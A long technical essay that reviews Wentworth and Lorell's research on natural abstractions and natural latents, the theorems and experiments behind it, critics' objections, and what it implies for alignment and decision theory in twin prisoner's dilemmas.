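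It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they would have to predict the consequences, and some actions might not fit into their model of the world. A premodern thinker's model, for example, would not have included genetic engineering. Observing people's behavior is not enough either, because it doesn't show how much they value the happiness of strangers their choices will never affect.

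An AI that adopts the person's model also adopts its errors, but the variables the person cares about may not exist in the AI's own, more accurate model. Wentworth concludes that researchers need a general way to match the variables in a model to things in the world, and to recognize when there is no match. He called this the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time. There is some hope of a solution because many concepts track real patterns. Even an alien with a very different mind could notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees. Several related problems are called the pointers problem, and Demski (2021) tried to separate them in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* because readers disagreed about which was the main one.

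This argument strongly supports the prerequisite claim for goals, because an AI cannot reliably pursue a goal if nobody can say what the goal refers to. It gives the claim much weaker support for decision theory, because Wentworth assumes that the person follows causal decision theory and has a clean boundary with the world. The pointers problem therefore arises even for an agent with no decision puzzles, and solving it would not settle whether that agent should take one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

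### Ontological crises

The same difficulty can arise within one agent when it changes its model of the world. Researchers call this an ontological crisis, because the agent's ontology, the set of things that exist according to its model, has changed. People handle some of these changes without effort. For example, a physicist who learns to think of matter as quantum fields can still want the tree in the garden to live. An AI would need a general procedure for preserving its goals through such changes.

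Wentworth thinks this is so plainly a problem of abstraction that he calls raising it "kind of a cheap shot". He answers that natural abstractions should stay the same when the lower-level description changes. In a box of gas, chaotic collisions quickly amplify any small uncertainty about the molecules' motion, until only a few quantities, such as the total energy, help predict what the gas will do. An observer who adopted a new theory of molecules would still need to know the energy.

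He and Lorell test their mathematics on a small version of the problem. They simulate a rigid object and represent it as a set of connected particles, as a grid of cells that light up wherever the object is, or as a mesh whose points the computer keeps recalculating. Applying a good theory to any of these representations should yield the same object, although their low-level variables are quite different.

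The derivation claim is most plausible here. If a theory could find the tree in both the old model and the new one, transferring the goal would take little more work. But this holds only for concepts that refer to something. Someone who wanted ghosts to be happy, and then stops believing in ghosts, still has to decide what to do about that wish. The method may also fail for concepts that depend on the makeup of a particular kind of mind, and a reader of the 2025 update suggested love and humor as examples. Reflection also involves more than preserving goals, because an agent that knows its successor has the same goal still needs some reason to trust the successor's reasoning.

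### The chemotaxis test

Wentworth tried to find a model of the world inside a real system. He chose chemotaxis, the behavior by which E. coli swims toward food. Because the cell is so small, its readings of the sugar concentration are very noisy, and it follows the trend over time. While the concentration is rising, it keeps swimming. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this process with differential equations, and Wentworth looked for a simple Bayesian model within them.

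He looked for a naive Bayes model, which treats several pieces of evidence as independent signs of one hidden fact. In 2019 he had illustrated it with a network of unreliable earthquake sensors. A seismologist gives each sensor one score for going off and another for staying silent, then adds up the scores. With well-chosen scores, the total is the log odds of an earthquake, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of an earthquake to the probability of none. A seismologist who picked the scores by intuition would be using a naive Bayes model without knowing it.

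The same idea gives a test for other systems. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be a system's inputs, and let f(x) be its output. For a hidden fact that is either true or false, the system contains a naive Bayes model if there are functions G, g₁, g₂ and so on, and a constant c, such that for every possible input

G(f(x)) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …

Here c is the log odds before any evidence, each g is the weight of evidence from one input, and G converts the system's output into log odds. Some systems fail the test, such as an alarm that sounds when exactly one of two sensors fires. For the equation to hold, G must have the same value whether or not the alarm sounds, so the output cannot carry any information about the hidden fact.

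The equations were linear in the unknowns, so Wentworth could try to solve them for the chemotaxis system. The problem was extremely unstable numerically, and he concluded that it was badly underspecified, like trying to work out two numbers from their sum alone. When many different solutions fit almost equally well, a tiny change in the numbers can produce a completely different answer. In 2019, a reader had already pointed out that constant functions solve the equation for any system. Wentworth agreed that some further assumption had to exclude them, but he was not yet sure which.

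His account of the run is a single paragraph in the 2023 plan, without figures, so readers cannot judge how severe the instability was. He takes the result to mean that his equation left out constraints people rely on when they see something as an agent. One likely constraint is that the variables in an agent's model should correspond to things in its surroundings, whereas the equation does not require the hidden fact to relate to sugar. Another is that only some parts of the world are natural to treat as things, presumably including agents. Both constraints concern abstraction, so if this diagnosis is right, the test supports the prerequisite claim.

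Another possible explanation is that naive Bayes poorly describes a cell that compares readings over time. There may also be no single fact about what a bacterium believes. A reader suggested this to Wentworth in 2019, arguing that beliefs and wants are a convenient way for observers to describe a complicated system, and that several descriptions may have different advantages, with none clearly best. Wentworth replied that some systems objectively implement a given model of the world and others do not. The chemotaxis result is roughly what we would expect if the reader were right.

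Deciding between these explanations would require adding the missing constraints and checking whether a stable answer appears. Wentworth does not report having done this. Even a stable answer would show only how the cell models its surroundings, not how an agent should choose or whether it can trust its successors.

### The objection from time

A research program of this kind may not finish before AGI arrives. In *The Plan*, Wentworth said that forecasts of AGI would hardly affect his strategy until they came down to about 18 to 24 months, and he repeated the figure in 2023. At that point he would stop working on foundations and "slap something together" from whatever he understood by then. He thought this would take less than a year, but the longer figure allowed for delays and a little trial and error. In 2021 he said that if he learned AGI was two years away, he would spend a few more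 months making his methods for extracting abstractions efficient, and then apply them to interpretability.

How close that point is depends on the forecast. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do not act to delay it. AGI would presumably come first, so on that timetable Wentworth would have to change course by about 2028, perhaps sooner.

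Wentworth's two estimates from the end of 2024 are further apart. If self-improving AI was then two or three years away, the switch is already due. If it was about ten years away, he has until about 2033. A reader of the 2025 update thought a case in between was plausible, with about five years left. None of these milestones is exactly what Wentworth meant by AGI, but the shortest estimate leaves a real chance that the switch is due about now.

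Wentworth replies that a partial understanding of abstraction is worth more than anything else he could produce. He never expected to solve the whole problem in two years. He expects even a slightly better grasp of abstraction to improve interpretability and to help engineers decide what to measure and which failures to look for. In his analogy, engineers in 1600 who wanted a mile-high tower as soon as possible would have done better to study materials and the strength of beams than to build taller and taller towers.

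He takes a similar view of handing the research over to AI. He compares people who try this to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The client's confusion limits the result far more than the expert's skill does. In the 2025 update, he and Lorell accept that they would have to hand over some work if time were short, but they expect human understanding to remain the main limit, because someone has to tell real progress from "slop". They plan to stay with foundations "until very late in the game", but this time they don't give a number of months.

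This reply is more convincing for interpretability than for the decision puzzles, because each incremental improvement in tools for examining networks is useful. The derivation claim is about what follows from a finished theory, so there is no reason to expect partial answers from a partial theory. If AGI arrives before the theory is finished, the prerequisite claim could still be true, but it would mean that nobody can solve the puzzles well in the time left. Someone who thought the puzzles mattered might then reasonably work on them directly, even with poor tools.

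It is also uncertain how much partial understanding to expect, because the work has gone more slowly than Wentworth first hoped. In December 2021 he wanted efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate by mid-2022. At the end of 2023 he and Lorell were still trying to make the theory work on an image-generating network. The five years he allowed for a general roadmap have passed, and at the end of 2025 the two were still looking for their next step.

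## What the theory of abstraction has established so far

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems are about information. Some describe which facts about one part of the world remain useful for predicting a distant part. Others describe when two observers with different models must have matching concepts. None is about choice, so the derivation claim depends on what else could follow from them.

The theorems use a few standard measures of information, all in bits:

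- H(A), the entropy of A, is how uncertain an observer is about A. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.
- H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, after the observer learns B. It is zero when B determines A completely.
- I(A;B), the mutual information, is how much learning B reduces the uncertainty about A. It is zero when A and B are independent. I(A;B|C) is the same quantity for an observer who already knows C.

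### The Telephone Theorem

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth treats the physical world as a game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and the last player usually hears something quite unlike the original. For example, heat from a toaster reaches a thermometer across the room through many layers of air, and each layer responds only to its neighbors.

Call the original message M₀ and the later ones M₁, M₂ and so on. Nobody can learn more about the original from a copy of a copy than from the copy itself, so I(M₀;Mₙ) never rises as n grows. It cannot fall below zero either, so it has to level off, which means that late steps in the chain lose almost nothing. For large n,

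P(M₀ | Mₙ) ≈ P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁)

A player far down the line and the next player would assign nearly the same probabilities to each possible original message. The later players therefore pass on almost perfectly any information that has survived that far. For example, if the players garble the words but always preserve the length of the message, the length survives.

The box of gas fits the same pattern if each message is a snapshot of all the molecules at one moment. Only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume survive. Wentworth believes that most human abstractions are summaries of this sort.

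The conservation only has to become perfect in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a third, throws the third away, and then does the same with each new piece. Every cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ. No single piece preserves the original length, but the average length of each generation stays close to that of the one before, because each generation averages over twice as many new errors. The variance of the average grows by σ²/2, then σ²/4, then σ²/8 and so on, and the total never exceeds σ². The average in every generation is therefore at least as good a guide to the original length as one direct measurement with error σ.

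Leon Lang, a mathematician who commented on the post, found the result close to a tautology, because an observer who keeps the whole distribution P(M₀|Mₙ) keeps everything that helps predict M₀. The rest of the theorem, in his view, amounts to the fact that information cannot keep disappearing forever. Lang thought Wentworth really wanted to replace the distribution with a quantity like a temperature or an average, but he saw no general way to find one.

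In March 2023 Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner published a long critique of the research, which included a rigorous proof of the theorem. They pointed out that the surviving information need not be small, since the theorem also applies to a line of players who repeat every word perfectly. Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to expect that a few numbers can summarize a distant system. The three also doubted that the limit is where to find everyday concepts. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out all information about it before it reaches another galaxy.

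The abstractions also depend on the direction of the layers. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Filan imagined a house that beams *The Simpsons* in one direction and its occupants' heart rates in another. Wentworth agreed that layers drawn in different directions could give different abstractions. He said he also had versions without layers that look for regions of the world that share a lot of information. He added that the mathematics did not yet address which kinds of agents would converge on the same abstractions.

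### Soares's objection about infinity

One version without layers relies on redundancy. An observer can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but can't work out from the far side how a single atom is jiggling. To separate these two kinds of information, Wentworth imagined repeatedly picking one variable, erasing its value, and drawing a new one at random, conditional on the values of all the others. This soon destroys information that only one variable held, but information shared by many variables survives because the others restore it. He sketched a proof that an observer who knows the surviving information can learn nothing more about the system from variables far enough along an infinite list.

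Soares, who had once pursued a similar idea at MIRI, questioned Wentworth at length to work out what this meant in practice. He found a counterexample in which the list kept returning to the same variable. Wentworth replied that the variables on the list must all be different, so the theorem needed infinitely many of them. Soares then constructed an infinite case whose answer differed from the limit of the answers for larger and larger finite cases.

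The theorem therefore implied nothing about any finite system. Soares wanted a theory that could explain why "window" is a natural concept, and there are only finitely many windows. He noted that physicists often use equations that work well in finite approximations and break down at infinity, whereas Wentworth's theorem had the opposite problem. Soares considered this fatal to the result as it stood, but thought someone could plausibly repair it.

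Chan, Lang and Jenner shared this concern and raised two others that also apply to finite theorems. One is that information theory ignores the effort of decoding. Good encryption can turn a message into a string that contains all the same information but that nobody can feasibly read. Two minds might therefore hold the same information in forms that neither could translate.

Another concern is that the results depend on how an observer divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of a marker. Their positions share information, since each reveals which side the other particle is on. A physicist could also describe the pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the center of mass then reveals the side, so the redundancy disappears even though the system is the same.

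Wentworth agreed about infinity and decoding, and said that both had been a major focus of his recent work. He disagreed about the choice of variables. He argued that everyone has a strongly preferred way to divide the world, into patches of space and time, because physical influences travel locally. One critic replied that center-of-mass descriptions are reasonable even though they don't divide the world this way. Locality seems to help with trees and gears, but it is less clear how it would help with concepts like "debt", whose instances have no particular location.

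The three critics also reported that a proof Wentworth had presented as progress in his 2022 update was wrong. The proof was supposed to show that natural abstractions produce probability distributions in the exponential family, a mathematically convenient class that includes the bell curve. Wentworth told the critics there was an 80% chance that the claim itself was false.

### Natural latents

At the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell worked mainly on natural latents, which largely solved the problem of infinity. The theory works with as few as two parts of a system, and its theorems explicitly allow for error.

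Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, such as separate regions of a gas. A variable L mediates between them if they are independent once an observer knows L (I(X₁;X₂|L) = 0). A variable M is redundant if an observer can work it out from either part alone (H(M|X₁) = 0 and H(M|X₂) = 0). A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both. Thermometers in the two regions give about the same reading, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one region from those in the other.

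When these conditions hold only approximately, the same quantities measure the error. For example, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines X₁ as approximately determining M if H(M|X₁) is close to zero.

The central result links any mediator to any redundant variable:

H(M|L) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|L) + H(M|X₁) + H(M|X₂)

If L mediates perfectly and M is perfectly redundant, every term on the right is zero, so L determines M. Intuitively, L must contain all the information the two parts share, which includes M because M is present in both.

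The proof takes three steps. Start with someone who knows L, and split their uncertainty about M into the amount that learning X₁ would remove and the amount that would remain:

H(M|L) = I(M;X₁|L) + H(M|L,X₁)

Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so the last term is at most H(M|X₁).

Next, consider the term I(M;X₁|L). M and X₂ together carry at least as much information about X₁ as M does alone, and the chain rule for mutual information splits the combined amount in two:

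I(M;X₁|L) ≤ I(M,X₂;X₁|L) = I(X₁;X₂|L) + I(M;X₁|L,X₂)

Finally, learning X₁ cannot remove more uncertainty about M than there is, so I(M;X₁|L,X₂) is at most H(M|L,X₂), which is at most H(M|X₂). Adding the pieces gives the inequality.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem for any number of parts, but their bound gets looser as the number of parts grows. They therefore recommend grouping parts together. For 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two parts gives a tighter bound than treating every roll as a separate part.

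### An example with shared and private bits

Suppose S, A and B are independent fair bits, X₁ consists of S and A, and X₂ consists of S and B. Then S is a natural latent, because anyone can read it off either X₁ or X₂, and once they know it, A gives them no information about B.

Any other perfect mediator has to include S. For instance, the pair (S, A) is a mediator, and it contains S. The bit A alone is not a mediator, because the two parts still have 1 bit in common when A is known, so I(X₁;X₂|A) = 1. The theorem therefore allows up to 1 bit of uncertainty about S given A, and the actual uncertainty is 1 bit because A is unrelated to S.

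Now add noise. Each part gets its own copy of S, and each copy is independently wrong 1% of the time. After looking at one part, an observer is still slightly unsure of S:

−0.01 log₂(0.01) − 0.99 log₂(0.99) ≈ 0.081 bits

S still mediates perfectly, but it is now only approximately redundant. If L is any other perfect mediator, then

H(S|L) ≤ 0 + 0.081 + 0.081 = 0.162 bits

So L must contain most of the 1 bit of information in S. If L is an imperfect mediator that leaves the parts with 0.05 bits in common, the limit rises to about 0.21 bits. The true uncertainty can be well below the limit. For example, the copy of S in X₁ is a perfect mediator, and knowing it leaves only 0.081 bits of uncertainty about S.

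The guarantee weakens quickly as the noise grows. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, the limit is 0.94 bits. At about 11%, the limit reaches 1 bit and the theorem no longer rules anything out.

*Natural Latents* works through a more realistic case. Carol has a coin whose bias is unknown, with all biases equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is very close to fair. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. Since the bias mediates perfectly between the batches, the inequality above implies that it must determine Carol's first result to within 0.058 bits. The paper's general bound is twice the larger redundancy error, or 0.12 bits.

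### What two minds are guaranteed to share

*Natural Latents* applies the theorem to two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each observer's variable mediates between the parts. If Alice's variable is also redundant, the theorem guarantees that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever his is. In principle, anyone who knew Bob's model of the world could work out Alice's concept from his.

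Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, or he could use X₂. The guarantee holds in both cases only if each part determines Alice's variable, which is the redundancy condition. If both observers use natural latents, each can translate the other's concept exactly. In the example with the bits, Alice would lose the guarantee if her concept were the pair (S, A), because Bob might track only S and be unable to recover A.

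If a concept in an old theory is a natural latent over two parts of the world, it carries over to any new theory that makes the same predictions about those parts and explains everything that links them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this result to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory, as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity.

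This is the theory's most useful result for ontological crises. If an AI's goal refers to a natural latent, and the AI then adopts a new model that meets the conditions, the new model must contain whatever the goal refers to. But the conditions are demanding. Agents usually change models because the new one predicts better, so its predictions will differ from the old one's somewhere, and the guarantee covers only the parts where the two models' predictions at least approximately match. Both models must also divide those parts in the same way, which is the choice-of-variables problem that Chan, Lang and Jenner described. Their concern about decoding also applies, because the theorem shows only that a translation exists, and an agent might be unable to compute it.

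Many systems have no natural latent at all. An exact one exists only if some quantity calculated from X₁ always equals a quantity calculated from X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that quantity. Few real systems meet these conditions. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate, so the size of the errors matters a lot.

### A conjecture that AI helped to settle

Wentworth and Lorell's original definition of a natural latent was looser. It required each part to contain everything the other part could reveal about the latent, but not to determine the latent. They call this looser kind "stochastic" and the stricter kind "deterministic".

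A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) illustrated the difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents with a bathroom mirror that fogs up at certain temperatures and a person who gets goosebumps at the same ones. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about the mirror by looking at the person's skin, and someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature that way. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent, although its exact value can't be determined from the mirror or the skin. A cruder variable, whether the temperature is in the range that causes fog, is a deterministic natural latent, because either the mirror or the skin is enough to determine it.

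Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a system has a stochastic natural latent with small errors, it also has a deterministic one whose errors are not much larger. The exact case was easy to prove, but the approximate case was not, and in April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. That August they announced that they had found one themselves and expected it to be the foundation for basically all their later work on natural latents.

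*Natural Latents* uses the stricter of two definitions of a natural latent because it gives much cleaner guarantees. A companion post explained that an earlier proof allowed this without covering fewer cases. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found that one step of the proof was invalid. The paper's theorems did not depend on that step, because they assume the stricter condition from the start, but it was no longer clear how many systems they covered.

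Gillen and Harwood continued working on the problem in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), where they described cases in which the faulty step produces an unbounded error. They still thought the conjecture was true because of numerical evidence, and guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two.

In August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models, Lorell published a proof of the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lorell proved that, for any two parts with finitely many possible states, the best deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of any stochastic one, where the constant C does not depend on the system. Another researcher had already written out the conjecture in Lean independently and without AI, and the proof settled that version too.

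In the first proof, C was 1,771, which is too large to be much use. With that value, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits could correspond to a deterministic one with an error of nearly 1.8 bits, more than all the information in a yes-or-no concept. Other researchers, also working with AI models, have since brought C below 7 and shown that it must be more than 2. With C at 7, the deterministic latent's error in the same case is at most 0.007 bits.

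A stronger version of Lorell's theorem is false. It would guarantee a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one, with only a modest increase in redundancy error. One reader posted a counterexample produced by Claude Opus 5. Take two bits that usually agree, and a variable that occasionally reveals the first bit and otherwise stays blank. The variable mediates slightly better than a constant would, and its redundancy error is tiny because it is nearly always blank. A deterministic variable cannot reveal a bit only occasionally, so it either reveals nothing and mediates slightly worse, or has a far larger redundancy error. Lorell's theorem still holds because it concerns the sum of the errors, which allows a deterministic latent to do a little worse on one condition.

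The proof restores the generality that Wentworth and Lorell wanted for their paper, but so far it has added little insight. Lorell declined to write the argument out in prose because it was so ugly, and hopes that a simpler proof will explain why the theorem is true. One researcher who helped extend the result did not think it was particularly important for the wider research program. The proof also leaves open another conjecture, which concerns whether a system always has an approximately deterministic redundant variable that contains all the others. Wentworth and Lorell offered a further bounty for that conjecture in May 2025.

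Sam Eisenstat has proposed a theory of concepts, called condensation, that rivals natural latents, and Demski has written about it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of alignment research, lists Eisenstat's and Demski's work alongside *Natural Latents* and estimates that the area has between one and ten full-time researchers. With so few researchers and more than one theory, it is too early to assume that a finished theory of abstraction would be built on natural latents.

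### Practical tests

Wentworth first developed the mathematics to test whether different minds converge on the same abstractions. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that no major experiment had appeared after more than three years of work.

By then he had made two small attempts, which he mentioned in his 2022 update but did not write up. He and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate the natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, but the attempt "basically did not work". The game seems a fair test for a theory of concepts because people who watch it soon notice stable blocks and patterns that glide across the grid.

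Wentworth had more success with a network that generates images, where he reported that calculating abstractions, in a certain local sense, worked quite well. In the comments on *The Plan − 2024 Update*, he explained that the network was small and trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and that the bar was low because he only wanted to move something in the picture in any natural way.

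The most ambitious test began in late 2023, when Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor. They planned to find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let users change them. If natural latents match human concepts, each change should alter something a person would recognize, such as the position of someone's head. They deliberately took the easiest and crudest option at every step, hoping that this might be enough or that they would at least learn something useful if it failed.

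The editor did not work very well, and they learned little from the failure. They now consider the project "a pretty major mistake". Wentworth judged that it had gone about as well as the MNIST experiment, but this time they had aimed much higher. They took shortcuts throughout, which may have caused the failure, so the result is weak evidence against natural latents. But the theory still has no practical success on realistic images to support it.

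They then spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. Engineers who simulate a fluid usually have to choose which summary quantities to track at each scale. A program that could find the natural latents might choose these automatically and make existing simulators obsolete. By the end of 2024 the work had produced nothing notable, and the two had moved on to a project with an image generator.

Several readers asked Wentworth why his team did not use language models, which most interpretability researchers study. He answered that he wants to learn how networks represent physical things such as dogs and people. A pattern in an image of a dog is closely tied to the dog, whereas a pattern in the use of the word "dog" is several steps removed. Some readers replied that text is much cleaner than a grid of pixels and closer to the concepts people use. Others thought networks should learn by much the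 same laws in either case. Wentworth's choice makes sense for testing a theory of physical abstractions, but any result would still have to carry over to the language models that developers deploy.

Chan, Lang and Jenner suggested a less demanding experiment. A researcher could take an image of a handwritten six and repeatedly erase a single pixel and redraw it to fit the rest. If redundancy captures what people mean by an abstraction, the image should remain a six, perhaps in the same handwriting, while the incidental details change. They acknowledged serious flaws in the design. Wentworth liked the idea but said he was trying to reach the right answers quickly and ran experiments only when they would help him do that.

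### What the theory still lacks

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell write that researchers can also, to some extent, use the conditions for natural latents to break a high-level description into its natural pieces, such as the separate wires and transistors of a circuit, or to sort things into clusters. But natural latents are not enough to answer the open questions listed in the update.

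The theory does not yet explain how to generate realistic detail from a summary. A natural latent summarizes the information distant regions share, but neighboring molecules also affect one another directly. To generate a realistic small patch of gas from its temperature, a program would first need realistic conditions at the edge of the patch, and nobody knows how to generate those either.

Representation is also unresolved, and the critics' point about decoding still stands there. Natural latents specify what information a summary must contain but leave its format mostly open. The boxes and lines of technical diagrams might be the natural format for high-level descriptions in general. But a reader suggested that people draw diagrams only of simple things because they cannot follow many causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C, because it would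 have too many arrows to read. If the reader is right, the format reflects human limits and would be a poor guide to how other minds represent the world.

They understand the representations inside trained networks even less. Ideally they would discover how a network stores the structure of its environment without first knowing that structure, then read it off the network. They expect to need singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings. Another reader objected that the standard version of this theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting, whereas real training moves in small steps between nearby settings, which limits what a network can find.

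The most important gap for the derivation claim is that natural latents do not supply laws. With natural latents, a researcher might discover that temperature, pressure and volume are the right variables for describing a gas, but not the gas law that relates them. An agent needs relations of that kind to make decisions, because it has to work out how the things it cares about would change if it acted differently. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent already has suitable concepts for the two bills and the money it will receive, but it reaches wrong conclusions about what would follow from taking each bill. Natural latents do not supply that information even in simpler problems, where the agent does not have to reason about its own output.

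## Can a theory of abstraction tell an agent how to choose when it has copies?

Natural latents do not include a rule for making decisions, so a defender of the derivation claim has to show how a theory of abstraction could yield one. Wentworth made one direct attempt in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* (2020). He considers two copies of a program running in identical surroundings. Both copies know the whole setup, and the outcome depends on what both do.

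Under functional decision theory, each copy should act as though it were choosing for both. Wentworth suspected that a theory of abstraction leads to a similar conclusion. He starts from the question of when a piece of running code can accurately be described as an agent, rather than from a view about what the copies ought to do.

The post is a sketch, and Wentworth warns that a lot of formal work would remain even after someone fixed its main problems. It is still the best available test of the derivation claim, because Wentworth starts from a definition of abstraction and tries to work out what an agent should choose in a Newcomb-like problem.

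### Drawing a box around an agent

"Agent" is an abstraction, just as "gas" is. A running program consists of loops, function calls and arithmetic. Someone who calls it an agent ignores these details and says only that, given its input, it outputs whatever maximizes a certain objective.

Wentworth tests whether an abstraction is valid by looking for independence. Astronomers can treat distant stars as points because, once they know each star's mass, momentum and position, the churning plasma in one star tells them essentially nothing about the plasma in another. In general, one draws a box around each component and replaces its contents with a summary. The abstraction is valid if, given the summaries, the details left out of one box are independent of the details left out of the others. (*Natural Latents* calls this condition mediation.)

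Two copies of a program fail this test if each has its own box. Let U₁ and U₂ be the details of the code in each copy, and let F₁ and F₂ be summaries of how each copy responds to its inputs. The test requires

I(U₁;U₂|F₁,F₂) = 0

Suppose an observer knows how the copies behave but has not seen their code, and eight equally likely programs would produce that behavior. Both copies run the same program, so examining one copy's code reveals the other's. The mutual information between them, given their behavior, is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and Wentworth would say that the abstraction leaks.

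He therefore puts both copies and their source code in a single box. All the shared details are then inside it, so the leak disappears. The pair still has to maximize something to count as an agent, because drawing a box around every running instance of a random script doesn't make them an agent.

One reader doubted that identical details could cause trouble, because two distant stars might happen to be identical without affecting a calculation of the sun's path. Wentworth replied that coincidences do no harm, such as two independent dice showing the same number. The abstraction fails when the details are systematically related. For stars, this would mean that predicting flares on one required knowing about flares on the others.

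The argument also assumes that the observer is uncertain about the program's structure. Wentworth compares the copies to two organisms of the same species, whose genomes carry information about each other. An observer who already knew the genome would learn nothing by sequencing a second organism, and this is a problem for the argument when the observer is the agent itself.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

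In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice. The table shows one copy's payoff.

| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **This copy cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **This copy defects** | 5 | 1 |

If each copy has its own box, it is a separate maximizer and treats the other copy's choice as a fixed fact about its surroundings. Defecting then yields 2 more if the other cooperates and 1 more if the other defects, so both defect and each receives 1.

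If we draw one box around both copies, they make a single decision that appears in two places. The copies then can't choose differently, which rules out the payoffs of 5 and 0. That leaves 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so both copies cooperate.

Wentworth thinks the main advantage of this approach is that it replaces vague questions about what an agent should do with concrete ones about whether a description is valid. Cooperating with a copy is "optimal" only if the set of possible choices differs from the one in standard game theory, and theorists disagree about which set to use. With an abstraction-first theory, they would define "optimal" at the start and then work out where the resulting description holds.

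But an accurate description of an agent does not by itself give it a reason to act. Suppose both copies run a program that always defects. One box per copy still leaks, because the copies share code. One box around both, described as maximizing the pair's payoff, is also wrong, because each copy receives 1 when both could have received 3. The test implies only that this program is not an agent with that objective. This doesn't guide an agent that is still deciding, because its decision determines which description will be accurate.

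### Copies that match only some of the time

Real copies may differ slightly, for instance because one is an older version. Suppose the two choices match with probability p, whichever action the agent takes. An agent that treats its own act as evidence about the other copy expects these payoffs:

- Cooperating: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p
- Defecting: 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, which means p > 5/7, or about 71%. If the copies match 80% of the time, the agent expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. If they match 60% of the time, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting.

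An agent that follows causal decision theory assigns a probability q to the other copy cooperating, and uses the same q whichever action it is considering. Cooperating is then worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1. Defecting is always worth more, so the agent defects even if it is 99% sure that both copies will make the same choice.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that neither evidential nor causal decision theory gets every case right and that a new account is needed.

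Wentworth's test cannot determine the 5/7 threshold, because the threshold depends on the payoffs, which are not part of the test. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rose from 5 to 9, the threshold would rise to 9/11, or about 82%. An evidential agent whose copy matched it 80% of the time would then switch to defecting, although nothing about the copies had changed.

Measuring the dependence between the choices directly would not help. Suppose each copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect overall. Learning one choice then provides 0.28 bits of information about the other whether the copies match 80% of the time or only 20%, because a copy that usually does the opposite is just as predictable. But an evidential agent cooperates in the first case and defects in the second.

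The test also doesn't show that an agent may treat its own act as evidence. Evidential and causal decision theorists can agree on every probability in the example, and so on every dependence between the copies, but still disagree about what to do. Drawing one box around both copies assumes that the agent chooses for both, which a causal decision theorist denies.

The same problem arises with causal diagrams. *Decision theory* presents Newcomb's problem as a diagram in which the agent's "innards" affect both its action and the prediction. The agent will take one box if it treats its innards as its choice, and both boxes if it treats only its action as its choice. The diagram is the same in both cases, so something else has to determine which part of it the agent should treat as its choice.

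### The gaps Wentworth found

Wentworth wrote that the approach had "huge glaring holes" and discussed two of them. One is that the leak may not matter. The leaked information is about how the copies calculate what to do, but their payoffs depend on what they do. An agent that cares only about its payoff seems to have no reason to care about the leak.

He tentatively answered that an agent should not know its own behavior in advance, because knowing it leads to paradoxes. If the agent doesn't know how either copy will behave, it can infer something about the link between their choices from the known link between their code. But he called this answer hand-wavy, and found it "kind of embarrassing" that he could not yet see why this kind of validity mattered.

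A natural repair is to consider only what the agent cares about. Garrabrant (2021) suggests in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* that a simple structure is a good abstraction of a complicated one if, given the simple structure, the complicated one provides no further information about anything the agent cares about.

This standard gets rid of the irrelevant leak, but it also removes Wentworth's reason for drawing one box around both copies. Anyone who knows exactly how each copy responds to its inputs can work out both payoffs without the details of the code, so drawing a separate box around each copy would meet the standard.

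The other gap concerns programs that behave identically without a common origin, like unrelated species that evolve similar traits. Their details are independent, so each program gets its own box, and both would defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Demski had argued that decision theory should deal with agents whose behavior matches for a reason, not those that just happen to match. Wentworth found this persuasive and deferred to him.

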